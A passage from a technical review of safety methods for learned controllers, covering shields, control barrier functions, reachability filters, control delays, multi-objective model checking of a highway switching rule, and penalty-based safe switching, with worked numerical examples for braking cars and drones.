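They also discuss two ways to reward a rejected action during training. The program can penalize the action, which teaches the policy to avoid it but does not guarantee that it will. Or it can give the action the same reward as its replacement. The reward then does not discourage unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. In both cases the shield must stay active after training. This makes the shield a critical component, since a policy that has always relied on it may be dangerous without it, as in the pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues.

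A fixed shield does not prevent a learning algorithm from converging, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. A shield that changes during training loses this property. Jansen and colleagues use such a shield. When the policy stops making progress, their program lowers δ until progress resumes.

### Control barrier functions

A table can list the permitted actions for a tank with six levels, but not for a car, whose position and speed can take infinitely many values. A safety filter can instead use a formula based on a barrier function *h*, which is negative outside the safe set.

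The earlier proofs with barrier functions concerned a finished policy. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey a version for machines whose actions are still open. In the simplest form, *h* is a control barrier function if every state has at least one available action that satisfies

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h,\qquad \alpha>0,$$

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes. If a sufficiently smooth controller always chooses such an action, and the gradient of *h* is not zero on the boundary, the machine never leaves the safe set.

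Consider again a car at distance *d* from a wall, with speed *v* and brakes that can slow it by at most *a*. It can stop in time as long as

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}\ge0.$$

Let *u* be the commanded acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. The distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed changes at rate *u*, so

$$\dot h=-v-\frac{v\,u}{a}.$$

Inserting this into the barrier condition and solving for *u* gives, for a moving car,

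$$u\le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right).$$

Suppose *d* = 30 metres, *v* = 20 metres per second and *a* = 8 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is 25 metres, so *h* = 5. With α = 1 per second, *u* can be at most 8 × (0.25 − 1) = −6, so the car must already brake hard. With α = 5, the limit is 8 × (1.25 − 1) = +2, and the car may still accelerate.

The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the policy's:

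$$\min_u\;(u-u_{\text{policy}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h\ge-\alpha h.$$

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. For the car, the filter leaves the policy's command unchanged if it is below the limit and otherwise lowers it to the limit.

The value of α determines how much performance the filter costs:

| α (per second) | Highest acceleration at 30 m and 20 m/s | Distance at which a car at 20 m/s must start to slow | Highest speed at 30 m without having to brake |
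|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 m/s² | 45 m | 15.3 m/s |
| 5 | +2 m/s² | 29 m | 20.4 m/s |
| 20 | +32 m/s² | 26 m | 21.5 m/s |

A car that waited until the last moment to brake fully would start braking at 25 metres. With α = 1, the car starts to slow 20 metres earlier, while with α = 20 it keeps its speed until almost the 25-metre point and then brakes abruptly. With α = 0, the condition would be *ḣ* ≥ 0, and the car would have to brake fully whenever it moved. Ames and colleagues explain that older barrier methods were more restrictive than necessary because they imposed this condition throughout the safe set.

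A large α has a drawback, because the guarantee assumes that the controller adjusts its command continuously. A computer holds each command for a step of length *T*. If it commands the highest permitted acceleration, the value of *h* at the end of the step is

$$h_{\text{next}}=h\left[1-\alpha T\left(1+\frac{uT}{2v}\right)\right].$$

The term in round brackets is close to 1 when the speed changes little during the step, so *h* can become negative if αT is much above 1. With α = 5 and a step of a quarter of a second, the car that starts 30 metres from the wall accelerates at 2.0 metres per second squared and ends the step 24.9 metres from the wall at 20.5 metres per second. It needs 26.3 metres to stop, so even with full braking it hits the wall at 4.6 metres per second, although the controller's command satisfied the barrier condition at the start of the step.

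A step of 0.1 seconds would be short enough for α = 5, but α = 20 would need steps of about 0.05 seconds or less. A slow computer therefore reduces performance, because the designer must choose a smaller α. Most machines have no exact formula for *h* at the end of a step, so the designer must add a margin for how far *h* could fall below its predicted value, like the error bound that Damare and colleagues subtract in their switching rule.

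The choice of *h* matters as much as α. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) first designed a cruise control that kept a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the car ahead. This rule did not account for the limits on braking, and in simulation the car exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration. The same rule could be dangerous with a stationary obstacle, because a car travelling at 40 metres per second would be 72 metres away at that gap but would need 100 metres to stop with *a* = 8. The team therefore derived further barrier functions from the greatest permitted braking force. Their function for lane keeping has the same form as the car's *h*, with the distance to the lane's edge in place of *d* and the sideways speed in place of *v*.

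That cruise control also shows how a filter can rank safety above performance. In its quadratic program, the safe gap is a strict constraint, while the desired speed of 22 metres per second is a goal that can be missed with a penalty. The car slows to match a slower car ahead and accelerates again when the road is clear. The proof guarantees the safe gap, but it guarantees progress towards the desired speed only when the two aims do not conflict.

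Engineers have also put barrier functions on a full-size aircraft, the VISTA F-16 jet, in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026).

### Predictive filters and reachability filters

For many machines, nobody can write down a good barrier function. A predictive filter instead simulates the machine or searches for a safe trajectory at every step while the machine runs, as Oh and colleagues describe it. A typical filter accepts the policy's action if it can be followed by a plan that avoids failure and ends in a set of states already known to be safe. Otherwise, the filter looks for the closest action that has such a plan. Fallback-Safe MPC and the Black-Box Simplex architecture use stored plans in much the same way.

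A predictive filter's performance depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the car's filter plans one second ahead and the only set known to be safe is standing still. The car must always be able to stop within that second, so it can't drive much faster than 8 metres per second, even on an empty road. Planning further ahead or enlarging the known safe set would permit higher speeds, but the first takes more computation during operation and the second takes more in advance.

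A reachability filter does most of its computation in advance, by finding the largest possible safe set. Let *g*(*s*) be the safety margin in state *s*, such as the distance to a wall, with negative values meaning failure. The program solves the equation

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\;\max_a\min_w V(s')\Big\},$$

where *s*′ is the state that follows action *a* and disturbance *w*. The solution *V*(*s*) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the machine acts as safely as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. The largest safe set contains every state with *V*(*s*) ≥ 0. This is the safety game again, with margins in place of the marks for dangerous states.

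For the braking car, the smallest margin is the distance left when it has stopped, so *V* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), which is the barrier function *h*. No controller could keep the car safe when *h* < 0, and the barrier filter gives up performance unnecessarily only through the choice of α.

A reachability filter can permit every action that keeps the machine in the safe set and intervene only at the boundary, so it need not slow the machine before then. Oh and colleagues call such a filter perfect if it uses the largest safe set, and prove that under suitable conditions it does not reduce return in the long run. But if the policy was trained without the filter, it may keep outputting unsafe actions at the boundary, which makes the machine chatter, switching rapidly between the policy's commands and the filter's.

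Finding the largest safe set takes a lot of computation. The standard method stores *V* on a grid of states. With 30 points along each axis, the grid has 900 points for a car with two variables, 729 million for a system with six, and about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a quadrotor with 12. In practice, grid methods are limited to about six continuous variables.

Oh and colleagues list applications in which a neural network approximates *V* instead, including walking robots, air traffic control and high-speed racing. The approximation makes these filters practical for larger systems, but if the network overestimates *V* in some state, the filter treats an unsafe state as safe. A guarantee then requires a proof about this second network, and such proofs get harder as the number of state variables grows, as they do for learned policies.

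### Shielding only where the policy is unproved

A shield that checks every decision uses computing time at every step, even in states where the policy always acts safely. Corsi and colleagues reduce this computing time by verifying the policy before deployment. A verifier divides the possible inputs into regions and proves that the policy obeys the safety rule throughout some of them. The remaining regions contain a violation or remain undecided. There can be very many of these, so a clustering program merges them into a more compact description. During operation, the system checks whether the current input lies in an unproved region and runs the shield only if it does.

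In the particle task described earlier, this saved 41 to 65 percent of the running time compared with a shield that was always active. It saved 20 to 71 percent in a second task, where a robot navigates to a target without a map. For the robot, however, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proof and used only probabilistic verification, so a region classed as safe may still contain a few unsafe inputs, for which the shield would be off.

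The method also gives up some fault tolerance. An ordinary shield checks the action itself, so it still works if a flipped bit has changed one of the policy's weights. This method switches the shield off in regions that were proved safe, so if a changed weight leads to an unsafe action there, the action goes through. The designer could prevent this by checking the stored weights regularly and turning the shield on permanently if they have changed.

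### When a fault changes the model

The proofs for shields and filters cover only machines that behave as a model permits. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the program therefore counts the game as won if the machine does something the model excludes.

Suppose a leak in the small tank raises the maximum outflow from 1 to 2 litres per step. The level can now fall by 1 litre per step even with the valve open. The old shield still opens the valve at 1 litre, and the tank runs dry. Solving the game again with the leak does not help, because the opponent can now empty the tank from any level, so no shield exists. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that the practical response is to lower the safety requirement, if possible. A designer who gave the leak a small probability could still compute a probabilistic shield.

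If a fault halves the car's braking, its stopping distance from 20 metres per second doubles to 50 metres. Even the cautious filter with α = 1 starts to slow it only at 45 metres, which is too late. Ames and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that the barrier condition brings a machine back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out of the safe set, because the condition requires a negative *h* to rise. But this works only if the machine can take an action strong enough to raise *h*, and outside its safe set the car would have to brake harder than its brakes allow.

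*Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) describes barrier functions for machines whose control limits change over time, with cruise control as the example. If something measures a gradual loss of braking force, such a filter could lower the car's speed in time. It cannot handle every sudden failure. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from an obstacle, is safe with good brakes, but if the braking force suddenly halves, the car needs 50 metres to stop and no command can prevent a collision. Only a filter designed for the weaker brakes would have kept the car slow enough, but it would also slow the car while the brakes are healthy, as would a switching rule designed for the weaker brakes.

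A model can also be incomplete. In an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked as a collision, but it can't ensure that the drone's camera recognizes an obstacle. If the sensors show only part of the state, the designer can compute a more cautious shield that permits an action only when it is safe in every state the machine might be in. This shield is much harder to compute and leaves the policy fewer actions to choose from.

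Newer methods learn the safety model from data, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Heck and colleagues note that combining an adaptive model with their shields could give provable safety if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed. Such guarantees are harder to obtain for faults, because there are few examples to learn from.

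## Delays, and checking safety and performance in one model

A shield or safety filter approves an action for the state that the sensors last measured. If the action takes effect half a second later, the machine may be in a state where it is dangerous. Reghenzani and Guo (2023), in *Software Fault Tolerance in Real Time Systems*, note that hard real-time systems must satisfy timing requirements as well as logical ones.

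### Why a late command is dangerous

Delays arise in the sensors, the computer and the motors. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), only the total delay matters for choosing an action. A sensor delay of 0.1 seconds and a computing delay of 0.2 seconds therefore have the same effect as a single delay of 0.3 seconds.

In the earlier braking example, a car driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second had to switch to the brakes 27.8 metres from the wall. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives a general formula for such distances. For a stationary obstacle, a car with speed *v*, greatest acceleration *a*, guaranteed braking *b* and response time ρ needs

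$$v\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b}.$$

The earlier example had *a* = 3 and *b* = 8 metres per second squared and ρ = 0.1 seconds, which gave the distance of 27.8 metres. An extra delay of 0.3 seconds raises ρ to 0.4 seconds and the distance to about 36.3 metres, of which the car covers 8.2 before the brakes respond. If the designer ignores the extra delay and the car accelerates until the brakes respond, it hits the wall at 11.7 metres per second.

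The formula assumes full acceleration during the response time because, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains, the car's behaviour in that period is arbitrary. Allowing for the delay reduces the car's permitted speed on every trip, even when its computer responds on time. At 27.8 metres from an obstacle, the car may drive at no more than 17.0 metres per second.

Shorter delays can matter when a task needs precision. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested large models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulated tasks with objects moving at 0.1 metres per second (only one centimetre in 100 milliseconds), a 100-millisecond computing delay cut the success rate from 71.5 to 40.5 percent in one task and from 86.5 to 74.0 percent in another.

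These models plan several movements at once, so the information used for a movement is, on average, older than the computing delay. Suppose the robot carries out five movements of 50 milliseconds each before using a new plan. By the formula of Wen and colleagues, the average movement relies on an image that is 200 milliseconds old. Starting a new computation as soon as the last one finishes reduces the average age to 125 milliseconds, but requires more computing. It also lets the robot keep moving while it computes, which helps in tasks that need continuous motion.

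A policy trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar sensitivity on a real robot. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the robot moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds, although training had not included random delays. Raising the computing time from about 5 to 60 milliseconds made the robot jitter and perform much worse.

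### Training and shields that allow for delay

One response is to tell the policy which actions are already on their way. If every action takes effect *h* steps after the observation behind it, the policy can use the extended state

$$(s_t,\,a_t,\,a_{t+1},\dots,a_{t+h-1}),$$

which combines the last observed state with the actions still waiting to take effect. With this state, the problem is an ordinary MDP again. Real delays vary, so many methods hold each action back until the longest possible delay has passed. This makes the delay constant but always as long as the worst case.

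Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, avoid the wait by having the policy send a table of actions. Each row is for a different arrival time, and the later entries in a row are used if no newer table has arrived. A buffer on the machine selects the row that matches the actual delay. In simulated walking and running tasks, this method had a higher average return than the methods it was compared with on all but one benchmark.

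Other methods change what the policy learns from. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a model of the environment that can handle observations arriving out of order. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) gives the policy the actions already committed and a fresh observation taken while a large model is still computing.

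A higher average return does not limit how often a late command causes a crash. To guarantee safety, *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) adds a worst-case delay to the safety game used to compute a shield. If the delay is two steps, the shield has the state from two steps ago and the two actions chosen since. It permits a new action only if the machine can remain safe whatever the environment did in the meantime.

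In one test, a robot collects treasures in a grid while avoiding a child who chases it. The team averaged 100 runs of 2,000 steps for each delay:

| Delay | Treasures collected | Shield interventions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 step | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 steps | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 steps | 26.8 | 122.0 |

The robot has to keep further from the child's last known position as the delay grows, so a three-step delay lowers its score by 37 percent. Longer delays also make the shield take longer to compute. For two simulated cars at a crossing, the computation took 13 seconds for a 0.5-second delay and 167 seconds for a 1.5-second delay. In a test with pedestrians, rounding in the model sometimes led the car into states where the shield had no safe action available, although no violation followed.

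This guarantee covers safety up to the assumed delay, but the effect on the score is only measured. Su and colleagues instead assign a probability to each delay and look for a switching rule that keeps several safety and performance averages within chosen limits.

### A timed automaton for the switch

Su and colleagues describe the switching rule as a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks. All clocks advance at the same rate, a transition can depend on a clock's value, and it can reset a clock to zero. The basic switch has one clock, *z*, and works as follows:

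1. The switch selects a configuration, which consists of a time limit *t* and a fallback controller.
2. It waits for the next observation.
3. If the observation arrives before *z* reaches *t*, the learned policy chooses the action.
4. If *z* reaches *t* before that, the selected fallback controller acts once the observation arrives. It keeps control until a further condition holds, such as a safe situation on the road.
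5. The switch resets *z* and starts again.

Other small automata count time steps and record whether the car is in its lane. Another makes the fallback controller act a minimum number of times before it returns control, which limits chattering. The automata run in parallel and change state together on events they share, so a designer can add a requirement without redrawing the whole diagram.

A state with several outgoing transitions is either a *choice state*, where the designer picks the transition (for example, a time limit of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds), or a *branching state*, where the environment determines it (for example, by whether the observation arrives in time). Su and colleagues require all transitions at a choice state to have the same condition, and those at a branching state to have mutually exclusive conditions. Without this rule, an optimization program could select the on-time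 transition for every observation, as if arrival times were up to the designer.

### From clocks to probabilities

The next step turns the automaton into an MDP. Design choices become actions, and each condition at a branching state becomes a probability. The MDP drops the clock and replaces the condition "*z* has reached 0.1" with the probability that a delay lasts at least 0.1 seconds.

The highway model needs 20 such probabilities, five for each of four configurations. The five are the chances that the fallback controller takes over, that it returns control, that the car is close to a collision, that the car follows too closely, and that the car is in its lane. Su and colleagues assumed that the delays have an approximately exponential distribution with an average of 0.2 seconds. They estimated the other probabilities by counting events in simulation.

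Su and colleagues motivate their method with rare delays, but the highway model describes a system that is late much of the time. Under an exact exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 seconds, 61 percent of delays exceed 0.1 seconds and 37 percent exceed 0.2 seconds.

Model checkers can compute expected totals, so each requirement has to be written as one. If a run has *n* steps and the model adds 1/*n* to the total for each step the car is outside its lane, the expected total is the average fraction of steps outside the lane. For a continuous quantity such as the time to a collision, the designer picks a threshold, and the model adds 1/*n* for each step the value is below it. Using several thresholds approximates the quantity's whole distribution.

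The highway model represents performance as a controller cost of 1/*n* for each action by the learned policy and 2/*n* for each action by a fallback controller. If the policy chooses a fraction *p* of the actions, the total is 2 − *p*. The model therefore measures performance by how much of the time the policy is in control, not by the return. A designer could add the return as another total, but would have to estimate the reward in each configuration.

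### Asking for several things at once

An achievability query checks whether any single policy for the MDP meets all the limits. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) gives an example in which one policy reaches two goals with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and another with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives 0.25 and 0.75. The answer is yes for limits of at least 0.2 and 0.7, which neither policy meets alone. It is no for 0.4 and 0.7, because no mixture meets both limits.

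The values that a finite MDP can achieve form a convex set with flat sides, because any two policies can be mixed in this way. The number of sides can grow exponentially with the size of the model, so listing them all is impractical. Forejt and colleagues instead explore the set by optimizing one weighted sum of the requirements at a time. This made their program up to 150 times faster than earlier ones based on linear programming.

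A yes-or-no answer is little help to a designer whose limits are slightly too strict. The convex query of Su and colleagues separates hard limits from soft goals. If *A* is the set of achievable values, the query is to

$$\text{minimize } \ell(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\in A,\quad l\le x\le u,$$

where *l* and *u* are the hard limits. The function ℓ measures how far *x* is from the soft goals. It must be smooth and convex, which means that the value at a mixture of two points is never above the same mixture of their values.

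The algorithm encloses *A* between two simpler sets. The inner approximation contains all mixtures of the designs found so far, so every point in it is achievable. The outer approximation contains every point that the searches have not yet ruled out. Each search minimizes one weighted sum and improves both approximations, because it finds an achievable point and proves that no design has a smaller sum.

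In a simplified example with two invented designs, switching late loses 2 percent of the return and leads to a failure in 8 percent of runs, while switching early loses 8 percent and leads to a failure in 2 percent. The designer sets a hard limit of 4 percent on failures and would like both the loss and the failure rate to be as close to 2 percent as possible.

1. Minimizing lost return alone finds the late switch, (2, 8). Minimizing failures alone finds the early switch, (8, 2).
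2. The inner approximation is the line between these points. The outer approximation contains all points with both values at least 2.
3. The best point of the outer approximation is (2, 2). The nearest mixture is (5, 5), which breaks the hard limit.
4. The program searches in the direction from (5, 5) to (2, 2), which means minimizing the sum of the two values. The smallest sum is 10, so the program removes every point with a smaller sum from the outer approximation.
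5. The best remaining point within the hard limit is (6, 4). It is also a mixture, with the late switch in one third of runs and the early switch in two thirds, so the program stops.

Su and colleagues prove that the algorithm always terminates. It reports that the query is infeasible exactly when no achievable point satisfies the hard limits. Otherwise it returns an achievable point *x* within the limits for which

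$$\ell(x)\le \min_{y\in A,\;l\le y\le u}\ell(y)+\varepsilon,$$

where the designer chooses the tolerance ε in advance.

The team's program, MOPMC, does much of this work on a graphics processor. When the switch model had 1.9 million states, MOPMC took 16 seconds on an achievability query, compared with 21 for Storm and 96 for PRISM, two established model checkers. A convex query took 92 seconds with the graphics processor and 741 without it.

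The advantage was larger with many requirements. In a model built for this test, Storm took 151 seconds for nine requirements and exceeded the 1,000-second limit with ten. For 100 requirements, MOPMC took 2.2 seconds and PRISM took 50 seconds. Methods that approximate the whole boundary from both sides work only for two or three requirements, according to *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe, 2026). The convex query avoids much of that computation because it refines the boundary mainly near the best point.

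Some of the timed convex queries stopped at a cap of 200 rounds, before the algorithm had finished. The theorem's error bound of ε therefore does not apply to them.

### The highway experiment

Su and colleagues tested their method in HighwayEnv, a driving simulator that they changed so that traffic keeps moving while the policy waits. They trained the policy without delays, using DDPG, a standard algorithm. With a fixed delay of 0.1 seconds, the probability of lane departure was 0.0001, the same as with no delay. It rose to 0.0328 at 0.15 seconds, 0.2316 at 0.2 and 0.5416 at 0.3.

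The time to collision is the time until the car would hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. Its tenth percentile, the value that the worst tenth of readings fall below, dropped from 28.0 seconds with no delay to 16.9 with a delay of 0.2 seconds. Random delays reduced it even when they were shorter on average. When they averaged 0.05 seconds, the tenth percentile was 18.9 seconds, compared with 27.8 for a fixed delay of 0.05 seconds, probably because a few of the random delays were much longer than the average.

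The team then added two rule-based fallback controllers, each with a time limit of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, for four configurations in total. The table gives the model's results for random delays averaging 0.2 seconds, with the controller cost converted into the share of actions that the policy chooses. A time to collision below 14.5 seconds counts as low, and a headway (the time gap to the vehicle ahead) below 4.0 seconds counts as short. These thresholds are the tenth percentile and the median for the policy alone, so its figures are 10 and 50 percent by definition.

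| Design | Actions by the policy | Low time to collision | Short headway | Outside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, in simulation | 100% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 11.5% |
| Controller 1 after 0.1 s | 15.2% | 6.8% | 31.6% | 16.4% |
| Controller 1 after 0.2 s | 11.1% | 6.6% | 31.3% | 16.4% |
| Controller 2 after 0.1 s | 6.7% | 3.1% | 18.6% | 17.5% |
| Controller 2 after 0.2 s | 6.6% | 3.1% | 19.1% | 17.5% |
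| Result of the convex query | 10.0% | 4.0% | 21.9% | 17.2% |

The fallback controllers do most of the driving in every configuration. Compared with the policy alone, they keep the car further from the vehicle ahead but let it leave its lane more often. Su and colleagues explain that the fallback controllers base their decisions only on headway and time to collision. No mixture of the four configurations can reduce lane departures to the policy's level, because the lowest figure possible in the model is 16.4 percent. None of the configurations leaves the policy in control throughout.

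In an achievability query, the team set limits of 2.0 for the controller cost, 4 percent for low time to collision, 23 percent for short headway and 17.4 percent for lane departure. MOPMC found that at least one design meets all four limits, but that none meets stricter limits of 1.9, 3.5 percent, 22 percent and 16.9 percent. The first set of limits did not constrain performance, however, because 2.0 is the controller cost if the policy never acts. The limit of 1.9 would have required the policy to choose at least a tenth of the actions.

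The convex query then searched for the design with the smallest mean squared error from the stricter limits. All four requirements were soft goals rather than hard limits, and the result missed those for time to collision and lane departure. An unweighted squared error also gives one percentage point of lane departures the same weight as one point less time under the policy. Su and colleagues note that a designer can use a weighted error instead.

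Finally, they ran the resulting design in the simulator with random delays of different average lengths:

| Average delay | Time to collision, policy alone | With the switch | Lane departure, policy alone | With the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 17.6 s | 17.3 s | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.15 s | 15.4 s | 19.4 s | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 s | 14.5 s | 23.7 s | 11.5% | 17.2% |
| 0.25 s | 13.4 s | 29.4 s | 19.2% | 26.8% |
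| 0.30 s | 12.7 s | 37.7 s | 28.5% | 35.7% |

At an average delay of 0.30 seconds, the switch added 24.9 seconds to the tenth-percentile time to collision but raised the probability of lane departure by 7.2 percentage points. At 0.10 seconds, it made both measures worse, although the median headway still improved by 0.4 seconds. A switch chosen for an average delay of 0.20 seconds can therefore do more harm than good when delays are short, so an engineer installing it would need to know the actual delays.

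### How much the hard limits guarantee

The highway query did not use the hard limits, but the method supports them, and Su and colleagues describe them as constraints that the system must be guaranteed to meet. Such a limit bounds an average over runs in the model. In the invented example, the mixture of the two designs meets the hard limit of 4 percent, but if the switch picks a design at random at the start of each run, a third of the runs have a failure probability of 8 percent.

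Averages over time steps have a similar weakness. The published highway model has 40 steps, so a lane-departure figure of 17.2 percent is about seven steps outside the lane in an average run. To keep the probability of any departure during a run below 1 percent, the designer could require the average fraction to be at most 0.00025. The query can include that limit, but it would be infeasible with these four configurations.

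Guaranteeing that a limit holds on every run is a different mathematical problem. *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (2026) belongs to a line of research on finding the best expected value among policies that satisfy a requirement with certainty. Applying this approach to delays would require an upper bound on the delay, which the shields of Cano Córdoba and colleagues also require. Exponentially distributed delays have no upper bound, so there is a small chance that the car receives no observation for a minute.

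An achievability query also proves only that some design meets the limits, so the switch has to follow that design. Bao and colleagues study the stricter question of whether every way of making the choices is safe, which matters when an unknown component makes them. An outer approximation contains every achievable point, so showing that it lies entirely within the safe region is enough to prove this.

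All of these results depend on the model. The highway model makes the Markov assumption, that the next state depends only on the current one, but its states contain no positions or speeds. At each step, the probability that the car is in its lane depends only on the configuration. A real car that has just drifted out of its lane is much more likely to be outside it a moment later than a car that was driving in the middle.

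The model's averages closely matched the simulator's. At an average delay of 0.2 seconds, the model gave 4.0 percent for low time to collision, 21.9 percent for short headway and 17.2 percent for lane departure, compared with 4.0, 22.0 and 17.2 percent in the simulator. This supports the calculation, but it is weak evidence about real roads because most of the model's probabilities came from the same simulator.

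Su and colleagues acknowledge that both the Markov assumption and the estimated probabilities could be wrong. They raised or lowered the 20 probabilities by up to 15 percent and repeated the convex query. The results spread more as the changes grew, but their medians stayed close to the original values. Each size of change gave 40 results, one increase and one decrease per probability, so they apparently never changed several probabilities at once, though a slower computer could easily raise all four takeover probabilities together. The medians also don't show the worst results, which matter most for safety.

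A stricter way to handle uncertain probabilities is to give each one a range and compute the worst result within the ranges, which Su and colleagues mention but leave for later. Another is to compute policies that perform well across a set of perturbed MDPs, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025) do in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*. Either approach would cover joint errors if the true probabilities lie within the assumed set.

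Su and colleagues reply to such concerns that their framework is mainly useful for supporting design, by giving engineers evidence about their assumptions and clear measures for comparing options. The highway results support this more modest claim. Once simulations of the four configurations had supplied the probabilities, the model quantified the trade-off between headway and lane departure and could compare mixtures of the configurations without a new simulation for each. Su and colleagues also note that a policy trained to adapt to elapsed time might need less help from a switch, and that fallback controllers may require extensive tuning.

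They plan to learn the MDP from data, rigorously analyze how errors in the probabilities affect the result, test in the more detailed driving simulator CARLA, and use the results to retrain the policy. They also want to cover long-run averages, which would suit machines that run indefinitely. Learning the MDP from data could improve the estimates, but a guarantee for a real car would also need a proven limit on how far the model differs from the car.

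## Theorems that cover safety and performance together

The limits in the highway study bound averages over runs. A stronger joint guarantee would show that a system never fails and also earns nearly the best return that any safe system could earn. The usual safety proof for a fallback controller does not provide this, as Miller and colleagues show with three states:

| Current state | Next state under the fallback controller | Next state under the learned policy |
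|---|---|---|
| *q*₀ (start) | *q*₀ | *q*₁ |
| *q*₁ | unsafe | *q*₀ |
| unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

Each step under the learned policy earns a reward of 1, and each step under the fallback controller earns nothing. The fallback controller fails from *q*₁, so the largest recoverable set contains only *q*₀. A switching rule that keeps the machine in this set rejects the policy's command at every step, and the return is zero. If the policy always kept control, the machine would alternate between *q*₀ and *q*₁ without failing, and the return would be 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. For γ = 0.995, this is 200.

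### A penalty large enough to rule out failure

Miller and colleagues look for the best safe switching rule with ordinary reinforcement learning and a modified reward. In every unsafe state, they replace the reward with

$$p=-\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)},$$

where *r*max is the largest ordinary reward and *n* is the number of states. Their theorem covers finite models in which each action has one predictable result and no ordinary reward is negative. If the best return under the modified reward is zero or more, a rule that depends only on the current state and achieves this return is safe, and no safe rule earns more. If the best return is negative, no safe rule exists.

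The proof compares the penalty with the most reward the machine could collect. Under a rule that depends only on the current state, the machine starts to repeat itself within *n* steps, so a run that ever fails does so at some step *k* < *n*. Ordinary rewards add up to at most *r*max/(1 − γ), even over an endless run. The discounted penalty at step *k* is γ*ᵏ*/γ*ⁿ* times that amount, so it exceeds the total possible reward because *k* < *n*. An unsafe run therefore has a negative return, while a safe run never incurs the penalty and has a return of at least zero.

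*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes an earlier design with a smaller penalty. It is a trained switch for a six-rotor drone whose fallback is to cut the thrust and open a parachute. The switch loses 1 point if the drone leaves its permitted region and α points if it opens the parachute. With α = 0.01 and no discounting, the parachute is worth opening only if the drone would otherwise have more than a 1 percent chance of leaving the region. Under the best rule, the switch leaves the parachute closed at smaller risks, so the designer sets the acceptable risk by choosing α. With the penalty derived by Miller and colleagues, the designer can't choose an acceptable risk, because no reward can make up for a failure.

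The drawback is that the penalty grows very quickly with the number of states. For γ = 0.995 and *r*max = 1, it is about 1,485 with 400 states, but with a million states it has about 2,180 digits. It exceeds the limit of the standard 64-bit floating-point format, about 10³⁰⁸, at about 140,000 states. Even a coarse grid with 30 points along each of four axes has 810,000 states.

When transitions are random, Miller and colleagues divide the penalty by the probability of the least likely path of *n* steps, which makes it even larger. If the rarest outcome of a step has a probability of 10 percent, the path's probability could be as low as 10⁻ⁿ, which would raise the penalty for 400 states to about 10⁴⁰³. Faults usually have a probability far below 10 percent, so the penalty could be higher still.

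### What the trained switches achieved

In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced *n* with the length of a training run, which was 150 steps in the simplest scenario and 400 in the others. The penalty then outweighs all possible rewards only if the failure happens within that time. Suppose a rule earns 1 per step and crashes at step 800, with a penalty of 1,485. Its discounted return is about 196 − 27 = 169. A safe rule that earns 0.5 per step has a discounted return of 100, so the crashing rule scores higher under the modified reward. Training could not correct this, because no run reached step 800.

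The theorem also concerns the best rule, but the learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has not been proved to find it. Safety is easier to check than optimality. By the argument above, any rule that depends only on the state and has a non-negative modified return is safe, whether or not it is the best. In a finite model without randomness, one run of *n* steps from the starting state is enough to check safety, but no single run can show that the rule is the best safe one.

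Miller and colleagues tested each switch after every round of training and kept the best performer among those that had caused no violation. In 100 randomized runs of each scenario, they compared that switch with a rule based on reachable sets, and neither method caused a violation. The table shows how much of the time each method left the untrusted controller in charge.

| Scenario | Learned switch | Reachable-set rule |
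|---|---|---|
| Car following another on a straight line | 65% | 20% |
| Vehicle following another on a curve | 57% | 7% |
| The same with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 89% | 48% |
| Four vehicles following a leader | 47% | 54% |

The learned switch was safe in the tests but not optimal. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the reachable-set rule did better in two scenarios. The learned switch took 3 to 6 milliseconds per decision, compared with up to 876 milliseconds for the reachable-set rule.

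They also trained switches with a reward for staying close behind the leader. In the simplest scenario, the switch trained this way used the untrusted controller only 6 percent of the time, yet the follower stayed about 6 percent closer to the leader. Maximizing use of the untrusted controller would therefore have been the wrong aim for that task.

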